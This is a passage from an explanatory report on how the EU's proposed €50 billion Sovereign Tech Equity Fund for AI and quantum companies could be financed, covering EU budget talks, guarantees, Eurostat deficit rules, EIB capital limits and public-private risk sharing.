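# How the EU's Sovereign Tech Equity Fund would be financed

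## What the Commission proposed and why

The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund (STEF) is a planned European Union fund of up to €50 billion that would buy stakes in European companies working on artificial intelligence, quantum computing and other technologies the EU considers critical. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, announced it on 25 November 2026 together with a draft law, the Quantum Act, which lays the legal groundwork for the fund. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to attempt calculations that ordinary computers cannot finish in any practical time. Most companies that build them earn little so far and will need outside money for years.

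Nobody has committed money to STEF yet. The Commission has set out what the fund is for and roughly how large it should be, but officials are still discussing how to finance it.

### The announcement

The Financial Times first reported the plan, citing two officials, and The News International's *EU plans €50 billion tech fund to reduce US, China dependence* (2026) relayed that report before the EU had responded. The Commission confirmed the fund within hours, on the day it presented the Quantum Act in Strasbourg (Stanciuc, *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*, 2026).

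The two officials described a fund that would make larger, riskier and longer-term investments than existing EU schemes. One of them called this the complete opposite of what the EU normally does and gave that as the reason for doing it, according to Kommersant's *FT* (2026), a summary of the Financial Times article. The fund would use EU money as seed capital to attract private investors, aiming to mobilise up to €6 for every euro put in.

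The Commission's own announcement, *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*, gives much less detail. It says the proposal "lays the groundwork" for STEF but doesn't give the fund's size, and the rest of the page covers quantum research, industry and security. Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026) adds that the Commission would set up the fund with member states, other partners and the European Investment Bank Group (the EU's public bank, owned by the member states, and its sister institution for smaller companies, the European Investment Fund). STEF would finance quantum and other technologies that the EU needs for its technological sovereignty and economic security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, argued to reporters that "no company should be obliged to leave Europe due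 to lack of finance."

The idea was about half a year old by then. In March the think tank CEPS (2026) proposed a Quantum Sovereign Fund, arguing that public money had given Europe excellent science but much less industry. In June the Commission floated a wider EU "equity capacity" that would buy shares in energy, biotechnology and advanced technology companies. It gave no amount, as Romano noted at the time in *EU focuses on artificial intelligence and chips and thinks sovereign wealth fund*, but suggested that the profits could go back into the EU budget. STEF follows the June version, so quantum companies would have to share it with other industries. GeekRadar's *Europe's Quantum Act has a €50 billion target* (2026) makes this point in response to headlines that treated the whole sum as quantum money.

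### Equity and the alternatives

An equity stake is part-ownership of a company. It gains or loses value with the company and gives its holder no right to a fixed payment. The holder of a stake in a young firm usually receives cash only when they sell it.

Governments can also support a company with grants, loans or guarantees. A grant is money the company keeps. It has to repay a loan with interest however well or badly it is doing, and if it goes bankrupt, its lenders are paid from what is left before its owners are. A guarantee is a promise to cover some or all of a lender's loss if the company cannot repay. The guarantor spends nothing unless that happens, although it has to keep some cash in reserve.

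In this invented example, a company needs €100 million. Investors agree it will be worth €500 million once the new money is in, so €100 million buys a fifth of it. The table compares what a public body would pay and get back, leaving out fees and later share sales that would shrink the stake.

| Support | Paid at the start | Company fails, nothing left | Company sells for €1.5 billion after seven years |
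|---|---|---|---|
| Grant of €100 million | €100 million | Nothing back | Nothing back |
| Loan of €100 million at 5% a year | €100 million | Only the interest received before the failure | €135 million back |
| Guarantee on half of a bank's €100 million loan | Nothing | €50 million to pay | Nothing to pay |
| 20% stake for €100 million | €100 million | Nothing back | €300 million back |

Unlike a loan or a grant, an equity stake pays more when the company does very well. That suits young technology firms, because they have no revenue from which to pay interest and a few big successes have to make up for many disappointments. A stake can also carry votes, which would give the fund more say than a lender or grant-giver has when a foreign buyer makes an offer. This matters because one of the fund's aims is to keep the companies based in Europe, according to *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to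 support European tech companies* (Kitson, 2026).

A fund pools money from several investors and spreads it over a number of companies. The investors usually stay out of individual deals. A manager finds the companies, negotiates the price, oversees the stakes and eventually sells them, normally for a yearly fee and a share of the profits. The EU's newest example is the Scaleup Europe Fund, which is for fast-growing companies past the startup stage. The Commission invests in it alongside founding investors that include Novo Holdings and Denmark's export and investment fund, according to the European Innovation Council's *Scaleup Europe Fund*. The private equity firm EQT manages it. Some EU money goes through a fund of funds, which invests in other funds and leaves their managers to choose the companies.

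### What the €50 billion is

Reports have given the €50 billion figure at least three meanings. Le Monde Informatique's *Quantum Act* (2026), citing the Financial Times and Reuters, treats it as a ceiling ("up to" €50 billion). GeekRadar describes it as a target, the size that the Commission wants the fund to reach. HedgeCo's *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, says that Virkkunen called it a "starting point" and that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, backs the figure.

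Some of the variation comes from outlets retelling other outlets' reports. Kommersant, working from the same Financial Times article, says the EU plans to raise €50 billion, omitting "up to". Techkoll's *EU-kommissionen föreslår techfond på 50 miljarder euro för AI- och kvantbolag* (2026), a Swedish summary of the Reuters report, also omits it. Kitson writes that the fund is "expected to total" €50 billion, which is firmer than anything in the Commission's announcement.

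The fund would probably end up smaller than a ceiling but larger than a starting point, and a politician negotiating a budget has reasons to prefer a starting point. No one has promised either sum. Le Monde Informatique reports that there is no official amount and that the size depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which governments are still negotiating. In *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?*, Stanciuc (2026) found that the 94-page proposal sets aside no money for research or companies.

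The Commission has also not said how much of the €50 billion would be public. EU investment figures often include the private money that public money is supposed to attract. The European Investment Bank's TechEU programme, for example, aims to "mobilise" €70 billion by 2027. STEF would be ten times the size of the Scaleup Europe Fund, which has a target of €5 billion, but its total is smaller than TechEU's. Stanciuc's claim that STEF would dwarf the EU's existing schemes is therefore right for the Scaleup Europe Fund but not for TechEU's headline figure. Such totals are hard to compare until the Commission says how much of STEF's money would be public and how much private.

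A much bigger number belongs beside this one. The Commission estimates that the whole push for technological sovereignty would take about €500 billion, HedgeCo reports, without giving a breakdown. The Commission did publish a partial list in June, in *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026):

- an additional €120 billion for semiconductors
- around €200 billion for data centres by 2036, mostly from the private sector
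- another €100 billion for cloud and AI initiatives, including large public computing sites
- €2 billion for open-source software

These come to €422 billion, excluding quantum. At full size, STEF would equal a tenth of the estimated €500 billion need. Much of the June list is buildings and machines, which companies can partly finance with debt, whereas STEF would supply companies with ownership capital, which banks are badly placed to provide.

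### The gap above €300 million

Officials justified the new fund by saying that existing EU funding doesn't provide large enough investments. According to HedgeCo's account of the briefing, the European Innovation Council, the EU's programme for early-stage technology companies, invests up to €30 million in a company at a time, and the Scaleup Europe Fund invests up to €300 million. A Commission official told reporters that the EU lacks "larger tickets aimed to finance our strategic companies" (a ticket is the amount a fund puts into one company in one investment). The official added that quantum companies often find growth capital outside Europe.

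The Commission completed the last legal steps for the Scaleup Europe Fund on 4 August 2026, as it announced in *Scaleup Europe Fund to start making investments* (2026). The fund made its first investments that autumn, starting with the Finnish satellite company ICEYE. Its sectors already include artificial intelligence, quantum technologies, semiconductors, robotics, space and biotechnology. STEF would therefore enter fields where the EU already has a fund, and would differ mainly in the size of its deals.

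The need for larger tickets may only partly justify a second fund. A ticket of €300 million is 6% of a €5 billion fund. Funds limit each investment to a small percentage of their capital so that one failure cannot sink them, and at 6% a €50 billion fund could put €3 billion into one company. But the Commission also hopes to expand the Scaleup Europe Fund to €25 billion, which PE Insights' *EU launches €5bn fund to back European scale-ups* reported before the fund existed. At that size, the same 6% would allow tickets of €1.5 billion. Real limits depend on a fund's rules, but these figures suggest that expanding the existing fund would close much of the gap. The case for STEF therefore has to rest partly on the greater risk and longer holding periods that officials also mentioned, which private managers and co-investors may find harder to accept.

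The lack of funding above €300 million is also specific to EU schemes, and private investors in Europe sometimes go higher. In September 2025 the French AI company Mistral raised €1.7 billion, of which €1.3 billion came from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. One deal doesn't show that such funding is widely available, and ASML is an unusual investor, but a European company with strong prospects can raise that much at home.

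### Where the shortage figures come from

Two different 5% figures appeared in coverage of the announcement, and they are easy to mix up.

One figure covers all venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies in return for equity. Stanciuc, citing the Financial Times, writes that Europe attracts only around 5% of the global total. The News International gives the same 5%, alongside 52% for the United States and 40% for China, without a source. All three numbers are in the 2024 report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, wrote at the Commission's request, so they are at least two years old and do not cover 2026. They also add up to 97%, which leaves 3% for Britain, India, Israel, Japan and all other countries, and that is hard to believe of any broad measure of venture capital. It is safe to conclude only that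 the EU's share is small for an economy of its size.

The other 5% figure covers only quantum technology. In July 2025, Profit by Pakistan Today reported Virkkunen as saying that only 5% of global private investment in quantum goes to Europe. She made a similar comparison at the press conference on 25 November, with 5% for Europe and 50% for the United States.

The amounts in euros come from Stanciuc's account of the Quantum Act, where they follow figures taken from the proposal itself. US quantum startups raised about €7 billion in 2025 and EU ones €1.1 billion. These amounts do not quite fit Virkkunen's percentages, because if €7 billion were half of the world total, €1.1 billion would be about 8% of it. Different years or definitions could explain the mismatch, but by either measure European quantum firms raise less than a sixth of what American ones do.

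European governments, however, have announced more public money for quantum than the United States has, at €8.6 billion against €5.3 billion. The European Parliament's *Quantum act* (2026), a briefing for its members, ranks combined EU and national public investment second only to China's. Europe also has around a third of the world's quantum companies. There is therefore good evidence that Europe's main shortage in quantum is private money. Coverage of the announcement includes no comparably specific evidence for artificial intelligence or the other technologies that STEF might invest in.

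### Is capital what Europe lacks?

Low investment can mean that investors have too little money for the good companies available to them, or that they see too few companies likely to earn a good return. Totals of money raised look the same in both cases.

The Commission takes the first view. In its June paper, it described a "structural shortage of private risk capital", above all of equity for fast-growing and research-heavy companies. The official's remark about quantum firms supports this only in part, because companies that raise money abroad do find capital, just not from European investors. The worry is that their ownership, and then their head offices, will also move abroad. Draghi counted 147 European startups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, and 40 of them had moved their headquarters abroad. This is probably the source of The News International's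 "nearly 30%".

The proposed Quantum Act would let public bodies buy quantum technology only from companies that are not controlled by a government, company or citizen from outside the EU, with an exception for partners the EU has approved. A quantum startup that gave control to an American investor could therefore lose its public customers in Europe, and public bodies are likely to be among the technology's first buyers. The Act would thus increase demand for large European investors while also preparing for the creation of one. I think this is the best argument for the fund in the case of quantum companies, although the Commission's own proposal would create part of the problem.

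Draghi put much of the blame on rules that differ from one member state to the next. In his account, they make it hard for companies to grow across Europe, so ambitious ones expand in the United States, which lowers the demand for finance at home. More capital does not remove that obstacle. EU-INC, a single EU-wide legal form for companies, is meant to remove some of it. Tech.eu's *Choose Europe* (2026) pointed out that in a speech in Munich on 3 December, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen set out plans to support startups but did not mention EU-INC. One speech is weak evidence of priorities, but the fund has certainly been launched with more publicity than EU-INC.

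Equity investors also need a way to sell their stakes, because they earn a return only by selling. The best price often comes from a stock-market listing, and Europe's larger technology companies have tended to list in New York, as the Swedish payments company Klarna did in September 2025. If investors expect few good sales in Europe, they will invest less at the start. STEF would add an early investor, but it would also need buyers for its own stakes later.

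Pension funds are well suited to investments that take ten years to pay off. They are often called cautious, and in much of the EU they are also small, because many countries pay pensions out of current contributions and build up no large fund to invest. Draghi put EU pension assets at 32% of GDP in 2022, against 142% in the United States. In September this year, the Commission and the European Investment Bank Group launched a voluntary pact to steer pension funds, banks and insurers towards growing technology companies (The Brussels Times, *New EU investors pact seeks to unlock €20 billion for tech scale-ups*, 2026). By November, fourteen institutions had declared an intention to channel more than €8 billion that way, and seven member states were committing around €2 billion to a fund of funds (The Brussels Times, *EU nations and investors pledge €10b to boost tech scale-ups*, 2026). A declared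 intention is much weaker than a signed commitment, but it suggests that some large institutions will consider such investments when offered a suitable vehicle.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Virkkunen's. Large investments from European owners are scarce, clearly so in quantum, and some companies leave partly for that reason. It does not follow that more money would keep most of them. At the 2025 rate, €50 billion equals about 45 years of private fundraising by EU quantum companies. Raising their funding to the American level would take an extra €5.9 billion a year, and even then the €50 billion would last more than eight years. A fund of this size makes sense only if artificial intelligence, chips and other fields supply enough companies worth buying into. Otherwise, such a large buyer would mostly push up prices, or crowd out private funds by taking deals they would have done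 anyway. HedgeCo points to both risks.

### What is known so far

| | Stated by the Commission | Reported from officials and briefings | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | No figure in the written announcement | €50 billion, as a ceiling, a target or a "starting point" | The actual amount |
| Money | No fixed budget in the Quantum Act | EU money as seed capital, mobilising up to €6 per euro | Where the public money comes from, and its share of the total |
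| Technologies | Quantum and others essential to sovereignty and economic security | AI and quantum computing named most often | Which companies qualify |
| Tickets | No figure in the written announcement | Larger than the Scaleup Europe Fund's €300 million | Minimum and maximum |
| Organisation | Set up with the European Investment Bank Group, member states and other partners | Direct stakes, held for a long time | Who manages the fund and who approves its investments |

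## Raising the public money

Officials have named the EU budget, the member states and the EIB Group as sources of public money for STEF. GeekRadar, drawing on the Commission's FAQ, reports that the EU would take a stake in the fund alongside governments and other public or private investors.

The amount of public money the fund needs depends on how much private money it attracts. In *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, Gupta (2026) calculates a public share of about €7 billion, based on the hoped-for six private euros for every public one. If officials meant six euros in total, including the public one, the share is a little over €8 billion. If private investors only match the public money, it rises to €25 billion. The governments now negotiating the EU budget don't know which of these sums the Commission will ask them for.

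### The EU budget and the Competitiveness Fund

The EU's seven-year budget, the Multiannual Financial Framework, sets a spending ceiling for each broad area, and the yearly budgets have to stay under those ceilings. The current framework ends in December 2027 and the next runs from 2028 to 2034. The EU treaties require revenue and spending to balance each year. A national government can borrow to buy shares, but the Commission can do so only if every member state agrees to an exception, as they did in 2020 for NextGenerationEU, the Covid recovery programme.

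Before the EU can spend money on a new activity, it normally needs a law permitting the activity and a budget entry to pay for it. The Quantum Act would be the law, and its text mentions "equity financing for strategic quantum companies and projects under STEF", according to HedgeCo's *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*. The Commission had little choice but to leave the budget entry to the next long-term budget, because Parliament and the member states still have to pass the Act, and by then the current budget will have almost run out. The EU can't commit money from the next budget until that budget exists. Naming an amount in the Act would also have required governments to settle one item before they had settled the total.

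The most likely source of EU money is the European Competitiveness Fund, which the Commission proposed in July 2025 as part of the next long-term budget. It would merge 14 existing funds worth €400 billion, or 22% of the budget, according to *European competitiveness fund* (Hallak, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament. SIEPS (2025), a Swedish institute for European policy research, puts the figures at €409 billion and 20%. The percentages probably differ because only one of the budget totals includes repayment of the Covid debt.

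STEF could draw on less than either sum. About €175 billion is for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which has its own regulation. That leaves about €234 billion, more than half of it for defence, security and space. The part for digital technology, where AI and quantum computing mostly belong, is about €51 billion. A €7 billion contribution to STEF would take 14% of that, and a €25 billion contribution nearly half. The Commission drew up these figures sixteen months before it announced STEF, so any money for the fund has to come out of something else unless governments add more.

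The Competitiveness Fund would at least make it legally simple to buy shares. The draft regulation published by the Council of the EU would allow loans, grants, equity and guarantees in every policy area the fund covers. Parliament and the Council, where national ministers vote, would decide on the regulation as equals, according to the European Parliament's *European Competitiveness Fund*. The Council can pass such a law by qualified majority, so no single government could block it. But the long-term budget needs unanimity, which lets any government hold out for a smaller total.

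If STEF's investments failed, all 27 member states would bear the loss on the EU's stake, roughly in proportion to their national income, because national contributions fund most EU spending. Money from this source could be available from January 2028 at the earliest.

### The budget talks in early December

By early December 2026 the governments had not agreed on a budget. The Commission had asked for nearly €2 trillion, the figure still given in the Council of the EU's *The EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034* (2026). On 21 November António Costa, who chairs the meetings of national leaders as president of the European Council, proposed a compromise of €1.78 trillion. The Brussels Times' *EUCO President Costa wants to cut EU budget by over €200 billion* (2026) puts that €204 billion below the Commission's €1.99 trillion. Some reports give lower figures for the same two plans. Público's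 *Costa propone recortar el presupuesto europeo para 2028-2034 hasta el 10%* (2026), for example, gives €1.58 trillion for Costa's plan and €1.76 trillion for the Commission's, because it uses 2025 prices, which exclude expected inflation. The cut is about 10% with or without inflation.

Parts of Costa's plan could help STEF. It would raise spending on competitiveness by 120% and on defence by 232% compared with the current budget (The Brussels Times, *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms*, 2026). National contributions would rise only slightly, from an average of 0.80% to 0.82% of national income. The plan relies instead on five new sources of EU revenue, including a levy on large companies' digital services and a share of tobacco taxes. Together with existing revenue, they could raise about €60 billion a year. New revenue sources need unanimous agreement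 and then approval in every member state, so part of the increase depends on money the EU does not yet have the right to collect.

National leaders met in Brussels on 26 November, the day after the Commission announced STEF, to negotiate the EU's seven-year budget. They ended the talks without a deal early the next morning, after more than twelve hours, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (2026). Germany and Sweden wanted a smaller budget with more emphasis on defence and security, while Spain and Italy wanted more money for farming and poorer regions. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, sought deeper cuts than Costa had offered, but Macron called the proposed cuts a "strategic mistake". Denmark, Sweden, Belgium and Austria skipped some of Costa's small-group meetings because they objected to the format.

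These positions are awkward for STEF because the governments that want to shift the budget away from farming and regional aid, which would help a technology fund, also want a smaller budget. Spain and Italy want a larger budget but would spend the extra money on other things. Of the governments whose positions were reported, only France clearly supports both a larger budget and a €50 billion fund. If Germany gets the deeper cuts it wants, Spain and Italy will defend farming and regional money harder, leaving the Competitiveness Fund as the largest new item to trim.

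Parliament wants a larger budget. In April it demanded 1.27% of the EU's national income, plus 0.11% to repay Covid debt. Costa offers 0.97% excluding the repayment, which is below the 1.11% agreed for the current budget in 2020, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan* (2026). By a rough conversion, Parliament's figure exceeds Costa's by nearly half a trillion euros over seven years, about ten times STEF's full size. Siegfried Mureșan, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, argued that Costa's total could not pay for competitiveness, defence and innovation without hurting farming and regional policy. Parliament can't amend the long-term budget line by line, but an absolute majority of its members must approve it, and Mureșan warned against taking that approval for granted.

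Leaders will try again on 17 and 18 December. Costa wants a deal by the end of the year because several countries hold elections in 2027, and Macron has said he will not be able to conclude the talks after 31 December. The Italian and Dutch prime ministers, Giorgia Meloni and Rob Jetten, say they are not bound by any deadline. Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reports serious doubt that leaders will give up their red lines in time.

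If there were no agreement in December, a year would still remain before the current budget ends. If there were still no agreement by then, the 2027 ceilings would continue under the treaties, so the EU would not run out of money. But the laws behind many spending programmes expire with the current budget, and the Competitiveness Fund can't start without its own regulation and an agreed amount. Existing activities might get emergency extensions. STEF could not, because it would be new, so a long delay would hurt it more than most programmes.

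### Cash or a guarantee

The EU budget can bear the risk of an equity stake either by paying cash into STEF in return for part ownership of the fund, or by guaranteeing an investment that a partner, most likely the EIB Group, makes with its own money. A guarantee costs less at the start because the EU sets aside only part of the promised sum, as a reserve called provisioning.

In this illustration, the EU supports €10 billion of stakes. If it uses cash, it needs €10 billion of budget. If it uses a full guarantee provisioned at 50%, it needs €5 billion, and the other €5 billion is a liability that later budgets must cover if losses exceed the reserve. The table leaves out fees and interest.

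| What happens to the €10 billion of stakes | EU paid €10 billion in cash | EU gave a guarantee and set aside €5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| They sell for €20 billion | €20 billion back | Full reserve released; the partner keeps the gain unless the contract shares it |
| They lose 30% | €7 billion back | €3 billion paid from the reserve, €2 billion released |
| They lose 80% | €2 billion back | €5 billion paid from the reserve, €3 billion from later budgets |
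| They lose everything | Nothing back | €5 billion paid from the reserve, €5 billion from later budgets |

The EU's final loss is the same in each of the bottom three rows, but the rows differ in when the EU raises the money and who gets any profit.

InvestEU, the EU's current investment guarantee programme, has a provisioning rate of 40%. The InvestEU Regulation of 2021 set up a guarantee of about €26.2 billion, with about €10.5 billion set aside to cover losses, and lawmakers have since enlarged it. At the same rate, the €10 billion guarantee in the example would need €4 billion at the start and leave up to €6 billion uncovered. A public share of €7 billion, all of it under guarantee, would need €2.8 billion. Even a much smaller Competitiveness Fund could provide that, which makes the guarantee attractive to negotiators who want to cut the budget but keep the headline figure. CEPS suggested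 a similar approach for its smaller quantum fund, which would be a dedicated instrument within InvestEU.

But InvestEU's 40% rate covers a mix of loans and equity across a large number of companies, most of which will repay. STEF would hold a few very large stakes in young firms in related fields, so several could fail at once if, for example, investors lost faith in quantum computing. Young technology portfolios also tend to lose value in their early years, because weak companies fail sooner than strong ones succeed. Calls on a guarantee could therefore come well before any profits. A prudent rate for STEF would have to be higher than InvestEU's, and that would use up much of the saving.

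Budget negotiators have lowered such rates before. The European Fund for Strategic Investments, InvestEU's predecessor, began in 2015 with a reserve equal to half of its guarantee. Two years later, lawmakers raised the guarantee from €16 billion to €26 billion and cut the reserve rate to 35%, so the reserve grew only from €8 billion to €9.1 billion. No disaster followed, though that fund held many loans as well as equity.

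A guarantee also supplies no money for buying shares, so someone else must have €10 billion to invest. Cash seems the better fit for a fund whose main attraction is the rare company that grows tenfold, because an owner shares in that growth and a guarantor may not. The Commission suggested in June that profits could return to the EU budget, which only makes sense if the EU holds stakes itself or negotiates a share of the gains.

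### The member states and the deficit

Governments could also pay into STEF directly. Each would need its parliament's approval but would not have to wait for the EU's long-term budget, so national money could in principle arrive before 2028 if STEF existed by then. Each government would bear losses only on its own contribution. Political will and the EU's fiscal rules would limit these contributions. The rules require governments to keep deficits below 3% of gross domestic product (GDP) and debt below 60%, or at least to bring them down towards those levels.

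Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, decides whether buying equity counts towards the deficit. It reasons that a government buying shares at a fair price is no poorer, because it has swapped cash for another asset. It then checks whether a private investor in the same position would expect a sufficient return, based on the company's record and plans and on whether private investors are putting in money on the same conditions. If the investment passes, it is a financial transaction and doesn't affect the deficit. If it fails, Eurostat treats it as a capital transfer, in effect a grant, and the whole amount adds to the deficit.

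Suppose a country with a GDP of €500 billion borrows €1 billion for STEF. If the investment passes the test, its deficit doesn't change. If it fails, the deficit rises by 0.2% of GDP. Debt rises by 0.2% of GDP in both cases, because the EU measures gross debt and doesn't subtract the value of shares. A later fall in the value of the stake wouldn't add to the deficit, but fresh money that the government puts in to cover losses usually would.

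The test conflicts with the officials' plan for larger, riskier and longer investments. The further STEF goes beyond what a private investor would accept, the weaker the argument that it expects a market return, and the more likely national contributions are to count as spending. Terms that make public investors absorb losses before private ones would weaken that argument further. A fund that invests beside private investors at the same price would be much less likely to add to national deficits, but it would also add less to what private money can do alone.

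If STEF also borrowed, its legal form could affect whether its debts counted as government debt. Eurostat added the debts of the euro area's first rescue fund, created in 2010, to those of the governments that guaranteed it. It did not do this for the permanent fund that followed, which it classed as an international institution in its own right.

Voluntary contributions tend to come from countries with money to spare. The European Tech Champions Initiative, a fund of funds that the EIB Group launched in 2023, started with €3.75 billion. Germany, France and Spain each put in €1 billion, so three of the 27 member states provided 80% of the money. Italy and Belgium added €250 million between them, and the EIB Group provided the rest. The newer fund of funds has a wider base. Seven member states were committing around €2 billion to it in November, but that is only 4% of €50 billion.

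Investors who provide most of a fund's capital normally expect most of the votes, and governments also expect investments at home. A STEF that depended on Germany and France for capital could easily end up favouring their companies, even if its rules didn't require it. Subsidies offer a precedent. Germany accounted for 53% and France for 24% of the state aid that the Commission approved under its relaxed crisis rules in 2022.

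A country's willingness and ability to pay also depend on its public finances and politics. France supports the fund, but its deficit exceeded 5% of GDP in both 2023 and 2024, and it would have the most to lose from an unfavourable Eurostat ruling. Germany has more room to borrow, but Merz is asking for a smaller EU budget. Germany might prefer to pay into the fund directly, where it could keep more control over the money. This would suit Portugal and Slovakia less well, because they have few companies large enough for a €300 million investment and little money to contribute in return for influence. EU money is their main protection, because it gives the Commission, and through it all member states, a say in the fund. Cutting the EU's share and asking national governments to make up the difference would therefore change who runs STEF as well as who pays for it.

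### How much risk the EIB Group can take

The European Investment Bank can provide money faster than the EU budget or most governments, because it already has funds, staff and a pipeline of deals. Its board of directors, on which every member state and the Commission have a seat, approves each financing operation. But the bank raises nearly all its money by selling bonds, and it can lend cheaply because its AAA credit rating, the highest available, lets it borrow cheaply. Large losses on shares would threaten that rating, and a downgrade would make everything else the bank finances more expensive.

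Investing a euro in a quantum startup's shares also ties up about four times as much of a bank's own capital as lending it to a typical firm. The Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, give speculative shares in unlisted companies a risk weight of 400%, against 100% for an ordinary loan to a company with no credit rating. The EIB isn't legally required to follow these rules but does so as good banking practice, and rating agencies use similar reasoning.

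The bank's statute also limits its loans and guarantees to a multiple of its subscribed capital and reserves, long set at 250%. In 2024 its governors, mostly the member states' finance ministers, backed an increase to 290%. The bank must subtract equity holdings from its capital base when calculating this limit, so putting €5 billion into STEF would lower its lending ceiling by €14.5 billion at the new rate. The bank has room under the ceiling, so this would not stop it from investing, but ministers who want it to finance railways, housing and defence would notice the trade-off.

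If the bank lost money on STEF, the loss would first reduce its reserves, which belong to the member states as its owners. Member states have paid in about €22 billion of the €249 billion of capital they have subscribed, and the bank could call on the rest in an emergency. A capital increase would let the bank take more risk, but its governors would have to approve it unanimously, and most of their governments are already arguing about the EU budget.

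The group's TechEU programme provides €70 billion of the group's own financing for 2025 to 2027, which the group hopes will lead to about €250 billion of investment. Only about €20 billion of the €70 billion is for equity and quasi-equity (loans whose repayment partly depends on how well the company does), while €40 billion is for loans and €10 billion for guarantees. At full size, STEF would be two and a half times as large as the equity part of TechEU, although STEF's total would include private money.

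The EIB Group's TechEU programme ends in 2027, just before STEF could receive its first cash from the new EU budget. The group could keep investing about €7 billion a year in equity and send part of it through STEF, which could make it a major investor in the fund. But much of this money already supports smaller companies through other funds, and moving it to STEF would only help large companies at the expense of small ones.

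The group also often makes equity investments whose risk is largely covered by others. The European Investment Fund invests mostly under mandates in which the EU or a government provides the money or covers losses. If the EIB Group invested €10 billion in STEF under an EU guarantee, the bank would provide the money and the EU budget would bear most of the risk. A press release could then list both the investment and the guarantee as contributions, although only €10 billion would reach companies. When the Commission publishes a breakdown of the public share, it will be more useful if it lists who bears the losses rather than who contributed.

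### The sovereignty fund that became a platform

The Commission announced a fund similar to STEF in September 2022, when von der Leyen promised a European Sovereignty Fund to support industries of the future. The United States had just passed the Inflation Reduction Act, with its large subsidies for clean technology made in America, and smaller EU countries feared that Germany and France would outspend them in response. A common fund would have let the EU compete without relying on its richest members to provide the subsidies.

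In June 2023 the Commission proposed the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform (STEP) in place of the fund. STEP was mostly a way to steer money in existing programmes towards digital, clean and biological technologies. It was to have €10 billion of new money as well, divided as follows:

- €5 billion for the Innovation Fund, which supports clean technology
- €3 billion for InvestEU
- €1.5 billion for the European Defence Fund
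- €0.5 billion for the European Innovation Council

When EU leaders revised the long-term budget in February 2024, they agreed to only the €1.5 billion for defence. InvestEU and the European Innovation Council, the parts closest to STEF's purpose, received no extra money.

STEP lost out because governments negotiated its funding in the middle of a budget period, when every addition needed unanimity. The Commission had asked for about €66 billion on top of existing plans, and governments granted about €21 billion of new money. They put aid for Ukraine first, interest on the Covid debt had risen steeply, and the countries that pay most into the budget wanted the Commission to reuse existing money before asking for more. STEP was easy to cut because it could still exist without the extra funds.

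After STEP had run for about a year, the Commission credited it with mobilising more than €15 billion, over ten times the new money that leaders had agreed. Most of this was existing EU money, in calls for proposals under programmes such as Horizon Europe and in regional funds that member states redirected to STEP's technologies. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much extra money Europe's technology companies received. Redirecting money can still be useful, since a region may gain more from a battery plant than from another road. InvestEU's reports use "mobilised" differently, to include private investment.

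Gupta found similar problems in other programmes. The EU's Chips Act of 2022 was meant to mobilise about €86 billion. The Commission directly managed about €4.5 billion (5%) of this, and the rest depended on governments and companies. In 2018, the Commission promised to raise EU funding for artificial intelligence to about €1 billion a year, and in April 2026 it announced €1 billion again. Gupta expects STEF to be "smaller and later than announced".

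STEF may have a better chance than the Sovereignty Fund did, largely because of its timing. STEP needed an addition to a budget that governments had already divided up, whereas STEF has been proposed while they are still negotiating the next one. Even Costa's reduced plan would more than double spending on competitiveness, so negotiators could give STEF several billion euros without raising the total budget. The Quantum Act would also write STEF into law, which never happened with the Sovereignty Fund.

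STEF faces similar pressures to STEP, though. The Commission again named a large total before it had the money, the same net payers want to hold spending down, and spending on Ukraine and defence is again competing for the same budget. STEP received 15% of the new money the Commission had asked for. If STEF likewise received 15% of its planned €7 billion in public money, it would have about €1 billion. Even with six private euros for each public one, the fund would total about €7 billion, not much more than the Scaleup Europe Fund's €5 billion target.

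STEF seems more likely to be filled with relabelled money than to fail completely. The Commission could reach an impressive total with little new money by counting future equity money from the European Innovation Council, the EIB Group's successor to TechEU and national contributions to other funds as part of STEF. This would be harder because a fund needs real cash to make an investment of more than €300 million, and private co-investors will ask how much it has before they commit their own. If the fund's details, due in February 2027, include an amount of EU cash and the programme it comes from, STEF will have got further than the Sovereignty Fund did.

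## Dividing money and risk between public and private investors

The Commission has not said what share of STEF's capital would come from public sources, meaning the EU budget, member states and public banks. Officials' remarks are consistent with anything from about a seventh to well over half. The public share determines how much private investors would have to contribute, and the terms they agree with public investors determine who bears the losses if the companies fail.

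### What officials have said about the public share

A Commission official told reporters that public money should work as "a catalyst to crowd in private capital", according to HedgeCo's *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*. Crowding in means attracting private investment that would not otherwise have been made.

The only available ratio comes from an unnamed official, who hopes for up to €6 for every euro put in. Gupta assumes this means six private euros for each public one, which gives a public share of about €7 billion. But according to Kommersant, the official was talking about EU funds as the starting capital. If the ratio applies only to EU money, the six euros could include money from governments and the European Investment Bank. For example, if the EU put in €7 billion, member states €10 billion, the bank €8 billion and private investors €25 billion,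 each EU euro would have mobilised just over six others, and half of the fund would still be public.

The table shows what different public shares would mean for a €50 billion fund. None of these shares is a Commission figure, and the first row is based on Gupta's interpretation of the ratio.

| Public share | Public money | Private money | Private euros per public euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | €7 billion | €43 billion | 6 |
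| 20% | €10 billion | €40 billion | 4 |
| 40% | €20 billion | €30 billion | 1.5 |
| 80% | €40 billion | €10 billion | 0.25 |

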